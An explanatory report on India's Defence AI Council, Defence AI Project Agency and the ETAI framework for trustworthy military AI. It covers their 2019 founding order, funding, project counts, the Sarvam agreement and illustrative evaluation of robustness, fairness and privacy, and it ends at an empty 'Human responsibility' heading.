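# India's Defence AI Council, Defence AI Project Agency and ETAI framework

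## What are the Defence AI Council and the Defence AI Project Agency, and what were they ordered to do?

India's Ministry of Defence created the Defence AI Council (DAIC) and the Defence AI Project Agency (DAIPA) to bring artificial intelligence into the armed forces. It set up both with a single four-page order on 8 February 2019. The Council, chaired by the defence minister, sets direction. The Agency, under the Secretary for Defence Production, sets standards for AI projects and reviews whether they are delivered on time and on budget. In July 2022 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, launched 75 AI products at an exhibition in New Delhi, according to his website. In October 2024 the ministry released ETAI, a framework for evaluating whether a military AI system is trustworthy.

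### The ministry and its parts

The Ministry of Defence has five departments, according to its *Annual Report 2024-25*, and people from four of them sit on the AI bodies. The Department of Defence, under the Defence Secretary, handles the budget, policy and dealings with Parliament, and coordinates the other departments. The Department of Defence Production (DDP) oversees weapons manufacture and 16 state-owned companies, known as defence public sector undertakings (DPSUs). These include Hindustan Aeronautics, which builds aircraft, and Bharat Electronics, which builds radars and other electronics. A third department handles research, and its secretary also chairs the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), a network of about three dozen laboratories. The oldest of its AI laboratories is the Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics (CAIR).

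The army, the navy and the air force each run a service headquarters. All three now come under the Department of Military Affairs, a creation of 2019, which the Chief of Defence Staff (CDS), India's most senior military officer, heads as its secretary. The same department contains Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff (HQ IDS), the joint staff that serves the three services together. HQ IDS has lately taken on AI work of its own: in October 2026 it signed a memorandum of understanding with the Indian AI firm Sarvam for projects across all three services, according to IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026). (The fifth department deals with veterans and has no part in this.)

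The same minister also chairs the similarly named Defence Acquisition Council (DAC), which clears major purchases, while the AI Council does not buy weapons. In October 2026 the DAC approved purchases worth ₹2.12 lakh crore (₹2.12 trillion), according to Hindustan Times' *Drones, artillery guns and helicopters* (2026).

### The 2018 task force

Both AI bodies began as recommendations. In February 2018 the DDP set up a task force to study what AI meant for national security. According to the order, quoted in Force India's *Task Force to Study Impact of AI on National Security Constituted*, it did so because AI is a dual-use technology that can support both economic growth and "military superiority", and because India had the engineers to exploit it.

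N. Chandrasekaran, chairman of Tata Sons, the holding company of India's Tata conglomerate, led the group. Its other members included Gulshan Rai, then the National Cyber Security Coordinator; the head of Bharat Electronics; representatives of the three services; and people from the space agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, the ministry, universities and think tanks. GKToday's *N Chandrasekaran Task force constituted to study AI application in military* lists the universities as the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru and the Indian Institutes of Technology in Mumbai and Chennai. It counts 17 members and Force India counts 18, probably because only one of them includes the chairman.

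The minister's goals for the task force included establishing a "tactical deterrent in the region", supporting peaceful and commercial uses of AI, imagining future weapons, keeping a check on non-state actors and mitigating "catastrophic risk", according to Fiinews' *Minister sets goals for Task Force* (2018). The order that followed does not repeat the phrase "catastrophic risk".

The task force worked quickly and submitted its final report to Nirmala Sitharaman, then defence minister, on 30 June 2018. In a statement quoted in NDTV's *Report On AI Use For Military Superiority Submitted To Defence Minister* (2018), the ministry asked her to accept the report and carry out its recommendations. According to OpenGov Asia, the members had consulted officers of the army, navy, air force and coast guard and representatives of all the state-owned manufacturers. The ministry's summary, as given by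 OpenGov Asia and in Fiinews' *Defence sector to use AI/ML* (2018), contained few specifics. The stated aim was to make India a significant power in defence AI, in fields from aviation and naval systems to cyber, nuclear and biological warfare.

A more useful official list came almost four years later, in a written reply to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, on 28 March 2022. Indian Defence Industries' *DPSUs Complete 26 of 61 AI projects* reproduces it. The ministry counted seven major recommendations:

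- make AI strategy part of defence strategy;
- establish the Council and the Agency;
- build a framework for managing data, with a data office and a data officer;
- expand data centres and set up a network of test beds;
- create a framework for working with industry and start-ups, covering intellectual property as well;
- run AI courses in all defence training institutes;
- earmark ₹1,000 crore a year for five years from the defence budget.

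(₹1,000 crore is ten billion rupees.) The same reply dates the task force to March 2018, apparently by mistake, since the 2019 order cites a founding order from February 2018.

### The order of 8 February 2019

Seven months after the report, the DDP issued the order, the Ministry of Defence's *Implementation of the recommendations of the multi-stakeholder Task Force* (2019). It covers the Council first and the Agency last, with clauses on strategy, training and money in between. The two bodies share some members but not all.

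| | Defence AI Council | Defence AI Project Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Defence minister | Secretary, Defence Production |
| Member secretary | Secretary, Defence Production | Additional Secretary, Defence Production |
| Armed forces | Chiefs of the three services; head of HQ IDS | Three representatives of the service headquarters; representatives of HQ IDS |
| Other officials | Defence Secretary; Secretary, DRDO; Financial Adviser (Defence Services); National Cyber Security Coordinator | Representatives of DRDO and of the state-owned manufacturers |
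| Outsiders | "Eminent representatives" of industry and academia | The same |

The ministry did not name the outsiders in the order, fix their number or explain who would choose them.

The Council has seven responsibilities. It must make the adoption of AI part of defence strategy, give strategic direction to the change, guide data sharing, and guide partnerships with industry. It reviews recommendations on acquiring technology and start-ups, and it reviews the "ethical, safe, secure and privacy assured usage" of AI in defence. It also works with government institutions and industry to set policies that deter social and technological misuse. Most of these duties involve guiding or reviewing, and only the last has the Council set policy. The ministry told the Council to meet twice a year, with extra meetings as needed, and described its focus as "high quality and speedy adoption" of AI-enabled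 systems at scale. The Council is therefore responsible for both speeding up adoption and reviewing its ethics, but the order has no clause on what happens if these aims conflict.

Clause 3 requires every defence organisation to build AI into its own strategy. This includes the three services, the coast guard, HQ IDS, DRDO and its laboratories, the state-owned manufacturers and the quality inspectorates. Under Clause 4, training centres must offer AI courses, and the service headquarters must pick candidates to sponsor for diplomas, master's degrees and doctorates. The ministry also encouraged internships and sabbaticals at technology companies.

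Clause 6 assigns the Agency ten practical tasks. The first concern a preferred "technology stack" (the common set of software, hardware and tools on which developers build) and standards for developing and delivering projects. The Agency also reviews how defence organisations categorise and rank "use cases" (the specific jobs they want AI to do), including the release of money by milestone. It tailors operating procedures, writes the policies on intellectual property and on choosing and contracting with industry partners, and reviews whether projects arrive on time, on budget and at high quality. The remaining tasks cover plans for scaling up projects, incentives for putting AI into existing systems, and the supply of skilled staff.

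The order has no clause creating the data office or the network of test beds that the task force wanted. However, the Agency may spend its money on infrastructure and on preparing data, and the Council is supposed to guide the implementation of all the recommendations. According to the ministry's reply to the Rajya Sabha, the services had written their own data policies and appointed their own data officers by March 2022.

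### An imagined project

To illustrate the division of labour, suppose the navy wants software that monitors coastal radar and camera feeds and flags small boats behaving oddly. The example is invented but based on the text of the order.

Naval headquarters would start by describing the use case, and it could pay for development from its own earmarked funds or ask the Agency for funding. The Agency would review how the project ranks against others and whether it counts as a component, a sub-system or a full system. If Bharat Electronics or a start-up took the job, the Agency's policies would govern the contract and determine who owns the trained model. The developers would use the Agency's preferred tools and follow its standards. Money would arrive in instalments, for example some on a working prototype and more after a trial at one naval station. Before the navy extended the software to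 the whole coast, the Agency would go over the scaling plan with the people who have to use the software.

If the coast guard held the best radar archive and refused to hand it over, the dispute would go up to the minister and the chiefs, because the Council is responsible for data sharing. If the navy later proposed that the software should cue a gun, the proposal would fall under the Council's duty to review ethical and safe use, but no clause requires a review of such a change. Under the order, the Council must ensure that issues "raised to" it get attention, so someone in the system would have to raise the matter first. If the navy wanted to buy the finished product in bulk, the decision would normally go through the ordinary procurement system, headed by the Defence Acquisition Council, rather than through either AI body.

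### The money

The task force asked for ₹1,000 crore a year for five years, or ₹5,000 crore in all. The ministry settled on two smaller streams. It allotted the Agency ₹100 crore a year for five years, and it told each service headquarters to set aside ₹100 crore a year over the same period for developing AI applications. Counting three headquarters, which fits the three seats they hold on the Agency, the sum is

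₹100 crore + (3 × ₹100 crore) = ₹400 crore a year, or ₹2,000 crore over five years.

The ₹400 crore a year was 40% of what the task force had requested. The Agency's share was ₹100 crore, a tenth of the request, or roughly US$14 million at the exchange rate of the time. The other ₹300 crore came from budgets the services already had, so it was more a relabelling than an addition. The task force had also proposed drawing its ₹1,000 crore from the yearly defence budget, but it wanted one large fund, whereas the ministry left the money in four separate budgets, one of them the Agency's.

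Five weeks earlier, the ministry had told the Lok Sabha, the lower house, that a single AI project for signals intelligence would cost ₹73.9 crore, according to Fiinews' *Defence Ministry works on AI-based solutions* (2019). That is about three quarters of the Agency's annual funding. The full ₹400 crore is about 0.06% of the total defence budget for 2025-26, which the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, puts at ₹6.81 lakh crore.

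The Council may review the need for funds "from time to time" and adjust them. Otherwise, the five-year commitment ended in March 2024, if it began with the financial year 2019-20. The next section covers whether the services and the Agency spent the money.

### What the order leaves out

The order is an executive instruction with no statute behind it, so the ministry can rewrite or withdraw it by issuing another order. The ministry called it an "Executive Order" in its 2022 reply. It does not require either body to publish minutes, report to Parliament or explain its decisions.

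It also gives neither body the power to block a system. No service has to submit an AI project to the Council before fielding it, and none of the Council's seven duties includes a veto. At most, the Agency could presumably withhold the next milestone payment on a project it funds, but it could not do this with a project that a service pays for itself.

The defence minister chairs the Council, which includes the three service chiefs, and can stop a programme without a formal veto clause. But that power belongs to the minister, so its use depends on who holds the office and how much attention they pay. A formal veto would at least require the question to be put on an agenda.

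The position of the Secretary for Defence Production seems a more serious weakness. The secretary chairs the Agency and is also member secretary of the Council, a post that in Indian committees usually means preparing the agenda and papers. The secretary's department also oversees the state-owned companies that build many of the systems. This arrangement is sensible for getting projects moving but less so for reviewing whether they are safe, because the reviewer is also responsible for the manufacturers.

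The order is also out of date. It refers to the Ordnance Factory Board, which the government broke up into seven companies in 2021. More importantly, it predates the Chief of Defence Staff (CDS), a post the government created at the end of 2019. The order gives a Council seat to the head of HQ IDS but not to the CDS, whose department now contains HQ IDS. It would be odd for the country's top officer to stay away from a council on military AI for that reason, and the minister may invite the CDS, but the ministry does not appear to have published any amendment to the membership.

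The ministry also does not appear to have published the date, agenda or minutes of any Council meeting. At two meetings a year, the Council should have met about fifteen times by the end of 2026. The ministry's release of August 2022, Press Information Bureau's *Enhancement of Capabilities of AI Technology* (2022), does, however, describe both bodies as set up. The most recent detailed account is in the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), a parliamentary report from March 2026 for which the ministry answered members' questions. The ministry described the Agency in the present tense, as working to speed up adoption and to bring the services and the state-owned manufacturers together on use cases and data. It mentioned the Council only in a reference to future plans "built on DAIC/DAIPA".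 When members asked about the risks of AI in lethal autonomous weapons, the ministry's answer did not mention the Council, although reviewing ethical and safe use has been the Council's job since 2019. ThePrint's *India developing lethal autonomous weapon systems, database of citizens’ crime risk* (2026) noted that the committee's report named no oversight body.

None of this proves that the Council has not met. It may meet regularly in private, and a body that discusses military data has good reasons to keep its papers closed. But the date of a meeting reveals little, and the Defence Acquisition Council, whose work is at least as sensitive, publicly announces what it has cleared.

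## What have these bodies delivered since 2019?

The Ministry of Defence gave its fullest public account of results in 2022, when it exhibited 75 AI products and twice told Parliament how many projects its manufacturers had finished. Most of the later evidence comes from the armed forces, especially the army.

### The launch of July 2022

On 11 July 2022 the ministry held its first "AI in Defence" symposium in New Delhi, where Rajnath Singh launched the 75 products. The event was part of celebrations marking 75 years of independence, which probably explains the number. In a statement reprinted in DRDO's *Newspapers Clippings* (2022), the ministry said the products came from the services, DRDO, state-owned manufacturers, private industry and start-ups from iDEX (Innovations for Defence Excellence), its scheme for bringing small firms into defence work. The Defence Secretary, Ajay Kumar, added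 that over 100 more projects were in development.

The ministry sorted the products into about a dozen categories, including surveillance, cyber security, robotics, logistics, manufacturing, speech analysis and lethal autonomous weapons. Analytics India Magazine's *75 massive tools launched at AI Defence Exhibition* describes each product. The categories are a poor guide to what the products do. For example, Anvesha, a chatbot that answers employees' questions about personnel matters, appears under autonomous and unmanned systems.

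BEML, a state-owned maker of heavy vehicles, built a driver fatigue monitor. A camera in the cab films the driver continuously, and software detects the first signs of drowsiness. The monitor has an obvious use in army convoys on mountain roads, but also in civilian trucking.

Garden Reach Shipbuilders & Engineers, a state-owned warship yard, built software that inspects welds. Shipyards X-ray welds to find flaws without cutting the metal, and normally a technician reads each image. The software reads the images instead, with 90% accuracy, according to Analytics India Magazine. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the errors are false alarms, which only require a second check, and how many are missed cracks, which remain in the hull.

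The battlefield systems include Silent Sentry, a robot that moves along a rail and covers gaps in a surveillance network. In the swarm drone project, each drone calculates whether it is about to collide with another and changes its path if so. The Storm drone enters buildings to help troops clear them where there is no GPS signal, and can carry lethal or non-lethal payloads.

By a rough count from the magazine's descriptions, 27 of the 75 products are for factories, offices, training schools, maintenance crews or civilian customers. At least seven have no evident military purpose. Two of these are for city traffic and two for mines; the others control the lights on earth-moving machines, predict equipment failures on the Delhi Metro and spot wild animals on railway lines. (BEML also makes mining machines and metro cars, which may explain some of them.)

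At most about 48 of the 75 tools could directly help troops, crews or intelligence staff, though someone reading the headlines might have thought all 75 added to India's fighting power. The factory tools may well be worth having, since a shipyard that finds bad welds early builds better ships.

### What "launched" meant

At the event, the minister released a book describing the 75 products, in print and online. The ministry also screened three it thought had good prospects outside the military: the fatigue monitor, the weld software and a voice transcription program from Bharat Electronics. It did not mention orders, quantities or delivery dates in its statement. The ministry called the products newly developed, but the book covered four years of work, so some projects probably began before the Council and the Agency existed.

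The descriptions in Analytics India Magazine show how far apart the products were in development:

| Product | Purpose | Stage described |
|---|---|---|
| Weld inspection software | Finds flaws in X-rays of welds | Had replaced manual inspection |
| Maintenance tool for gun fire-control systems | Warns of failing circuit boards | Developed and deployed |
| Silent Sentry | Covers gaps in surveillance | Army design bureau had shared the design for production in large numbers |
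| Alloy design | Helps to find new metal alloys | A project to design a framework |
| Blockchain file sharing | Secures files that state-owned manufacturers exchange | Proposed |

"Launched" therefore covered everything from software a shipyard was already using to an idea for a file-sharing system. Even "deployed" means little without the number of guns or their location.

Evidence that the forces later bought any of the 75 is patchy. The DRDO clippings from the day after the launch include a news report that the army would test AI-enabled unmanned all-terrain vehicles in Ladakh the following month, but that was a trial, not a purchase. Drone swarms have gone beyond trials. *AI in Modern Warfare* (Joshi, 2026), an article for the Observer Research Foundation, a New Delhi think tank, reports that the army acquired its first offensive swarm in February 2023. NewSpace Research and Technologies,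 a Bengaluru start-up, helped to develop the swarm, which can reportedly strike at least 50 km into enemy territory. The air force has also contracted Veda Aeronautics, a Delhi company, to supply 200 AI-powered drones for swarm attacks.

Joshi does not connect either purchase with the 2022 launch. The army had already displayed a swarm of 75 drones at its annual parade in 2021, so this work was well under way before the exhibition.

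More than three years after the minister launched an AI driver-fatigue monitor, the army was still exhibiting the technology. It showed such a device at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Joshi, who does not name the maker. The device may have been BEML's product, a later version or something the army built itself.

The manufacturers are still pursuing AI. The May 2026 magazine of the state-owned companies' association, SCOPE (2026), has articles about AI at BEML, Garden Reach, Goa Shipyard and several other arms makers. The one on Yantra India, a successor to the old ordnance factories, describes six "smart manufacturing" initiatives, which again means AI in the factory.

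### Counting projects

According to Joshi, the ministry drew up an AI roadmap for the state-owned manufacturers in August 2019, six months after the order. The roadmap assigned projects to each company, and the ministry has given Parliament two progress counts. By 28 March 2022, the companies had completed 26 of 61 projects, or 43%, according to the reply reproduced by Indian Defence Industries. IndiaAI, a government portal, gives the same figures in *AI and defence a perfect combo for India to combat enemy*. By 1 August 2022, the companies had completed 40 of 70 projects, or 57%, according to the Press Information Bureau.

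The companies finished 14 projects in four months, after finishing 26 in the 31 months following the roadmap, so their pace roughly quadrupled. Projects that start together often finish together, which may explain the increase. The exhibition, a public event with the minister three weeks before the second reply, also gave companies a good reason to declare projects complete.

The ministry did not define "complete" in either reply. It could mean a working prototype, a successful trial, a delivery or daily use by a regiment, and these can be years apart. A chatbot and an autonomous patrol boat each count as one project. The count leaves out work by DRDO, the services and the start-ups, which built many of the 75 products. It also does not show which projects failed or which ones nobody wanted once they were finished. Because the ministry added nine projects between the two replies, the percentages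 do not measure progress through a fixed list.

A later count is hard to find, so the fate of the other 30 projects is unclear.

The August reply also lists some results that are easier to interpret. DRDO had issued a framework and guidelines for its own AI projects, and all its system laboratories had started AI groups. The 2019 order had required AI training, and the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology, a university under the ministry, had trained more than 1,000 professionals in AI and machine learning.

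### The missing accounts

In August 2022 the ministry told Parliament that the Department of Defence Production had "earmarked" ₹100 crore a year for AI projects for the armed forces, the same sum that the order had promised the Agency. Earmarking money is not the same as spending it, and there is no readily available figure for what the Agency paid out or to whom. The same is true of the money that each service was supposed to set aside. It is also unclear whether the ministry renewed the Agency's funding, changed it or let it lapse after the fifth year. (Some commentators give India's defence AI budget as ₹1,000 crore a year, but that was the task force's request.)

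The general defence budget is not detailed enough to show spending on AI. The parliamentary Standing Committee on Defence's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026) breaks capital spending down by service and by type of equipment, such as aircraft, ships and vehicles. AI systems bought with capital funds would probably fall under "other equipment", along with guns, radars and ammunition. That category comes to ₹84,848 crore for 2026-27, and the Agency's annual allotment would be about 0.1% of it. Some AI spending, such as software subscriptions and training, may not count as capital spending.

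Without accounts, nobody outside the ministry can work out what a completed project cost, or whether the Agency ever used its main leverage, the power to release money as projects met milestones.

### The sceptical view of 2024

By early 2024 a sceptic could argue that India had plenty of military AI products but no real programme. The defence ministry had not published a military AI strategy. Projects were spread over the ministry, 16 state-owned companies, DRDO and the three services, and in practice no single body set priorities among them. Funding was tiny relative to the defence budget, and DRDO struggled to recruit young engineers who could earn far more in private companies. There was very little monitoring of whether finished systems worked.

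The best evidence against this view comes from Operation Sindoor, India's brief military campaign against Pakistan in May 2025. Lieutenant General Rajiv Sahni, who ran the army's information systems during the operation, said in October 2025 that AI tools had "enhanced surveillance, intelligence, and precision targeting", as Joshi reports. Sahni named ECAS, a system that collates and analyses electronic intelligence, as well as predictive modelling and weather forecasting. The army also used Trinetra, an application that works with its Project Sanjay to give commanders at different levels a single picture of operations and intelligence.

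At the February 2026 summit, Lieutenant General Dinesh Singh Rana, head of the Strategic Forces Command, said predictive AI tools had also helped the army counter Chinese attempts to overwhelm its positions at Yangtse, on the disputed border, in December 2022. Observers had assumed that the United States warned India in advance.

Senior officers made these claims about their own service's systems, without giving error rates or any comparison with how the army would have managed without them. Still, the army has named tools it used in a real conflict, which goes beyond exhibiting products, and on this point the sceptical view of 2024 looks out of date. But it is not clear that the Agency was responsible for this success. Neither ECAS nor Trinetra appears under that name among the 75 products of 2022, and Joshi's article does not credit the Agency with any part in them.

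The complaint about coordination has proved more accurate. In March 2022 the ministry told Parliament that each service had identified its own key areas for AI projects and was working on them with start-ups and universities. Two days later, according to IndiaAI, Bharat Electronics signed an AI agreement with the army's design bureau alone. The air force has its own AI unit, UDAAN, which was developing software for planning air campaigns.

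Separate software for each service makes sense up to a point, because a submarine hunter and an infantry commander have different needs, but the services also need each other's data. Joshi argues that without integrated data from all three services, AI models cannot cross-reference information and the military will lack a full picture of operations. Joshi also cites Subimal Bhattacharji, a technology adviser, who blames slow adoption on the procurement bureaucracy, rivalry between the services and a risk-averse culture.

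In *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of Modern Warfare*, Vikramaditya, a serving naval officer, similarly argues that India's main problem is the lack of a network architecture, data standards and institutions that would let its capabilities work together, rather than a shortage of capabilities. This criticism bears on the Council, which has been responsible for guiding data sharing since 2019. Vikramaditya proposes limited AI deployments that are immediately useful while India builds the data and network foundations.

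There is now more written strategy. The army has drawn up a roadmap for deploying AI by 2026-27, according to unnamed sources quoted in *Army plans rollout of AI by 2026-27* (Dutta, 2025). It covers drone swarms, combat simulations and real-time battlefield monitoring, as well as simpler tools such as chatbots and programs that summarise long reports. At the 2026 summit, officials confirmed a plan to embed AI and data analytics across the army's systems by 2027, according to Elets eGov. But this plan covers only the army. The ministry's separate 2025 capability roadmap lists for manufacturers what the forces expect to need, so it is evidence of demand rather than delivery.

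Parliament's committees provide little information on the bodies' performance, but the ministry's answers to the communications committee in March 2026 suggest that coordination was still incomplete seven years after the order.

### Has the initiative moved to HQ IDS and the services?

Sarvam announced its agreement with HQ IDS, the joint staff, on 27 October 2026. The agreement runs for five years, according to Rediff's *India's Defence Gets AI Boost With Sarvam Partnership* (2026). Sarvam will design, develop and deploy AI applications for operations, training and decision support, and then provide technical support. Business Standard's *Sarvam to build AI framework for Army, Navy and Air Force* (2026) reports that the three services will share foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular jobs), infrastructure for AI agents, and systems for analysing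 maps and images. Chanakya, a separate, firewalled division of Sarvam, will do the work.

The company lists focus areas well beyond office software, including target acquisition and combining data across the "sensor-to-shooter loop", the chain from detecting a target to firing at it, with humans overseeing operational decisions. Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities* (2026) lists milder-sounding areas of collaboration: AI applications, research, knowledge management, training and decision support. The two lists are compatible, since "AI applications" is broad enough to include the uses the company describes.

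The agreement is meant to address the coordination problem. According to IANS, lessons from one service's projects can inform the next. However, it is a memorandum of understanding, which normally sets terms for cooperation without committing the buyer to a particular purchase. A shared model also does not require the navy to give its radar archive to the air force. In early December 2026, the agreement is less than six weeks old, which is much too early to count it as a result.

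Leadership on defence AI appears to be shifting away from the Agency. HQ IDS signed the Sarvam agreement, which would give the services something very like the common "technology stack" that the 2019 order assigned to the Agency. The tools that officers credit with success in Operation Sindoor also suggest this shift, as does the army's decision to write its own roadmap.

There are good reasons not to dismiss the Agency, though. The order did not set it up to build or run systems, and left most of the planned money with the service headquarters, so a strong role for the services was part of the design. HQ IDS has seats on both the Council and the Agency, and may have consulted them about Sarvam without announcing it. IANS describes the agreement as advancing the ministry's direction on military AI, and HQ IDS's role is to "facilitate" the company's work with the services.

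The armed services seem to lead on applications and HQ IDS is starting to take over the shared technology, while the Agency remains the link to the state-owned manufacturers. This is an inference from who signs agreements and who speaks in public. Minutes or accounts from the Agency could easily overturn it.

HQ IDS also has limited money. The capital budget for the joint staff rose by a third for 2026-27, to ₹3,139 crore, but that is only 1.4% of all defence capital spending, according to figures from the Standing Committee on Defence. The joint staff has often had trouble spending its capital budget. Over the three years to March 2024 it used a little over half of its original allocations, and in the first nine months of 2025-26 it spent ₹477 crore of ₹2,353 crore. If the Sarvam projects grow large, the army, navy and air force will probably have to pay for most of them.

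## What does the ETAI framework ask of a military AI system?

The Chief of Defence Staff, General Anil Chauhan, and the chairman of DRDO, Samir Kamat, launched the Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework and an accompanying set of guidelines in New Delhi on 17 October 2024. The two documents give developers a method for building trustworthy AI for the armed forces and evaluators a method for judging it. Nearly all public information about them comes from one official statement of about 300 words, which DRDO (2024) reprinted in its news digest and the government's IndiaAI portal carried almost word for word.

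At the launch, Chauhan congratulated the Scientific Analysis Group, a DRDO laboratory, for developing the framework, though some accounts attribute it to CAIR, another DRDO laboratory. The group is best known for work on codes and ciphers, where practitioners assume that an opponent will study a system and try to break it. This fits Chauhan's concern that military AI must withstand attack as well as work as intended.

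The statement does not mention the Council or the Agency, although the 2019 order made the Agency responsible for setting standards for AI projects and the Council responsible for reviewing ethical use. Either may have contributed privately, but ETAI is publicly a DRDO project. Suma Varughese, then the DRDO director general for computing and cyber systems, said DRDO would play a key role in implementing it.

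### Principles, criteria and measures

ETAI has three levels. The top level consists of five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The second consists of criteria for judging whether a system meets each principle. The third consists of measures, listed in the guidelines, which are the practical steps developers take along the "AI pipeline", from collecting data through training and testing to use in the field.

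For example, under robustness, a criterion might be that a drone's navigation software keeps its position error below 20 metres when it loses satellite signals. The measures might include adding recordings of lost signals to the training data and repeating the flight tests after every software update. (The drone and the figure are invented.)

The full text of the framework and guidelines does not appear to be public, so nobody outside the defence establishment can examine the criteria, the levels of risk or any thresholds a system must reach. It is unclear whether ETAI contains numerical thresholds.

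Varughese called ETAI a "risk-based assessment framework". Under such a framework, evaluators generally check a system more thoroughly the more likely it is to fail and the more harm a failure would do. Software that picks out targets, for example, needs a much more thorough check than a chatbot that answers questions about leave. DRDO has not explained how ETAI grades risk, who assigns the grade or what a high grade triggers.

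Which systems receive close inspection would also depend on whether the grading scheme focuses mostly on mission failure or on harm to civilians. Kamat spoke of preventing "mission failures and unintended consequences". Overlooking an enemy patrol is a mission failure, while mistaking a farmer's lorry for a military one could have unintended consequences.

### The five principles in technical terms

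DRDO listed the principles without defining them, but engineers use most of these words in fairly settled ways.

A reliable system does its job, with an acceptable error rate, in the conditions its designers planned for. Robustness is how well it handles other conditions, such as snow when the model was trained on desert footage. Ideally, the system still works tolerably, or at least signals that it may not be able to handle the input. Neural networks often do neither, because they can give a confident answer to an input unlike anything in their training data.

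Safety means that a failure does not cause unacceptable harm. It depends on the whole machine as well as the software. For example, a drone that loses its radio link might land, circle or fly on. Security concerns failures that someone causes on purpose. An adversary can insert bad examples into the training data, design inputs that cause a trained model to make errors, or steal the model and study it for weaknesses.

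Transparency starts with records of where the data came from and how the developers trained and tested the model. Explaining a single output is harder because a large neural network contains no readable rule for an inspector to look up. Software can highlight the part of an image that most influenced a decision, but it doesn't explain why that part mattered.

Evaluators usually test fairness by comparing error rates between groups of people, since an average over everyone would hide any differences. If face-matching software at a checkpoint wrongly flags 1% of one community and 4% of another, innocent people in the second community are four times as likely to face questioning.

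Privacy is a technical problem because models can memorise personal details from their training data. One strict standard, differential privacy, limits how much any single person's record can affect the result. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's record. A training method M meets the standard if, for every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

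Under differential privacy, the smaller the number ε, the less anyone can learn from the model about whether a particular person was in the data. ETAI may use this standard, a looser one or none.

The principles can also conflict. Testing for fairness may require records of which communities people belong to, information that privacy rules restrict. Details of how a model works help both inspectors and attackers. Evaluators need a way to settle such conflicts, and DRDO has not published one.

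### An invented test: cameras on a fence

Suppose a base installs cameras with software that alerts guards to intruders. The numbers below are invented, and the test illustrates the general method rather than ETAI's own. Evaluators run the software on short video clips with and without intruders, in clear weather and in fog. They also film volunteers approaching behind a sheet printed with a pattern designed to confuse the software.

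| Condition | Intruders missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 50 of 10,000 (0.5%) |
| Fog | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 300 of 10,000 (3%) |
| Clear weather, patterned sheet | 65 of 100 (65%) | Not tested |

If there is fog 10% of the time and intruders without sheets arrive at random, the overall miss rate is

(0.9 × 2%) + (0.1 × 18%) = 3.6%.

The cameras would pass if the limit were 5%. But intruders can choose their weather. If half of them wait for fog, the miss rate becomes

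(0.5 × 2%) + (0.5 × 18%) = 10%,

and the same cameras fail. The result depends on an assumption about the enemy, so a criterion that only set a limit of "5% on average" would leave the most important question open.

Even at the low false alarm rate of 0.5%, software that judges one clip a minute, or 1,440 a day, raises about seven false alarms a day in clear weather. On a foggy day it raises about 43. If an intruder comes once a month, the guards will face over 200 false alarms per intruder even in clear weather, and they may well stop checking them. Making the software more sensitive would catch more intruders in fog but also raise more false alarms. The right balance depends on what the base is protecting and how many guards it has.

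In perfect weather, the sheet defeats the software about two times in three. The ordinary tests did not reveal this weakness because nobody in those clips was trying to fool the cameras. With only 100 trials, the true figure could plausibly be from 56% to 74%. Passing this test would show only that the software resists the tricks the evaluators had thought of, and an opponent can keep trying new patterns.

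They would also ask whether the false alarms fall mostly on herders who graze animals near the fence, and how long the base keeps pictures of them. They would want to know whether a guard can see what set off an alert, and whether the guard post gets a warning when a camera loses power or simply stops getting alerts from it.

The level of risk depends on what the cameras are connected to. If the software only alerts a guard, a false alarm sends him out to check unnecessarily, but if it directs a gun, a false alarm could kill a herder. Evaluators should therefore demand far lower error rates before approving software that directs a gun.

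### What other governments have published

Two European documents show how detailed a text of this kind can be without exposing any particular weapon. The European Defence Agency, an EU body that supports military cooperation, published papers on trustworthy military AI in 2025. Its *TAID Annex 02 Trustworthiness Properties* defines properties and gives ways to measure them. Reproducibility, for instance, is the degree to which developers get the same or similar results when they rebuild a model from the same inputs by the same process. One metric for it is the standard deviation, which measures how widely results spread around their average.

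To apply this to the cameras, the developers could train the model five times on the same data. If the five versions missed 1.8%, 1.9%, 2.0%, 2.1% and 2.2% of intruders, the standard deviation would be about 0.16 percentage points. If they missed 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 3.5% and 4%, the average would still be 2%, but the standard deviation would be about ten times larger, and the base might get a version that misses 0.5% of intruders or one that misses 4%. Someone must still decide how large a standard deviation is acceptable.

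The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), published in November 2024, a month after ETAI's launch, assigns duties. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones. Project teams must define the conditions in which a system will operate, set performance targets for those conditions and demonstrate them with a degree of confidence that matches the risk. They must also define and demonstrate how the system responds to inputs that are outside its design but reasonably foreseeable, which for the fence cameras would almost certainly include fog.

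The British directive also shows what "risk-based" can mean. Each use of AI gets a rating based on the likelihood and impact of harm that could remain after safeguards. Decisions on "critical" uses go to one of the ministry's most senior officials or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Decisions on "major" uses go to a defence-wide committee, and those on "minor" uses can stay with the organisation running the project. If a system in use behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must withdraw it until the right level of authority has reviewed it.

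The British text also has gaps. It leaves error rates to each project, and teams may adapt requirements they cannot meet if they assess the added risk. In the cover note, the ministry described the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state". The second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a guide for British defence project teams. Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow wrote a 2026 paper, listed by PulseAugur, on the practical challenges of implementing the directive.

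Outsiders can compare the UK Ministry of Defence's conduct with its published duties. For example, each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and all had done so by the time the ministry issued a progress report in 2025, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Nobody can check ETAI in a similar way. India could follow the British example and publish the duties while keeping sensitive test methods secret.

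### Human responsibility

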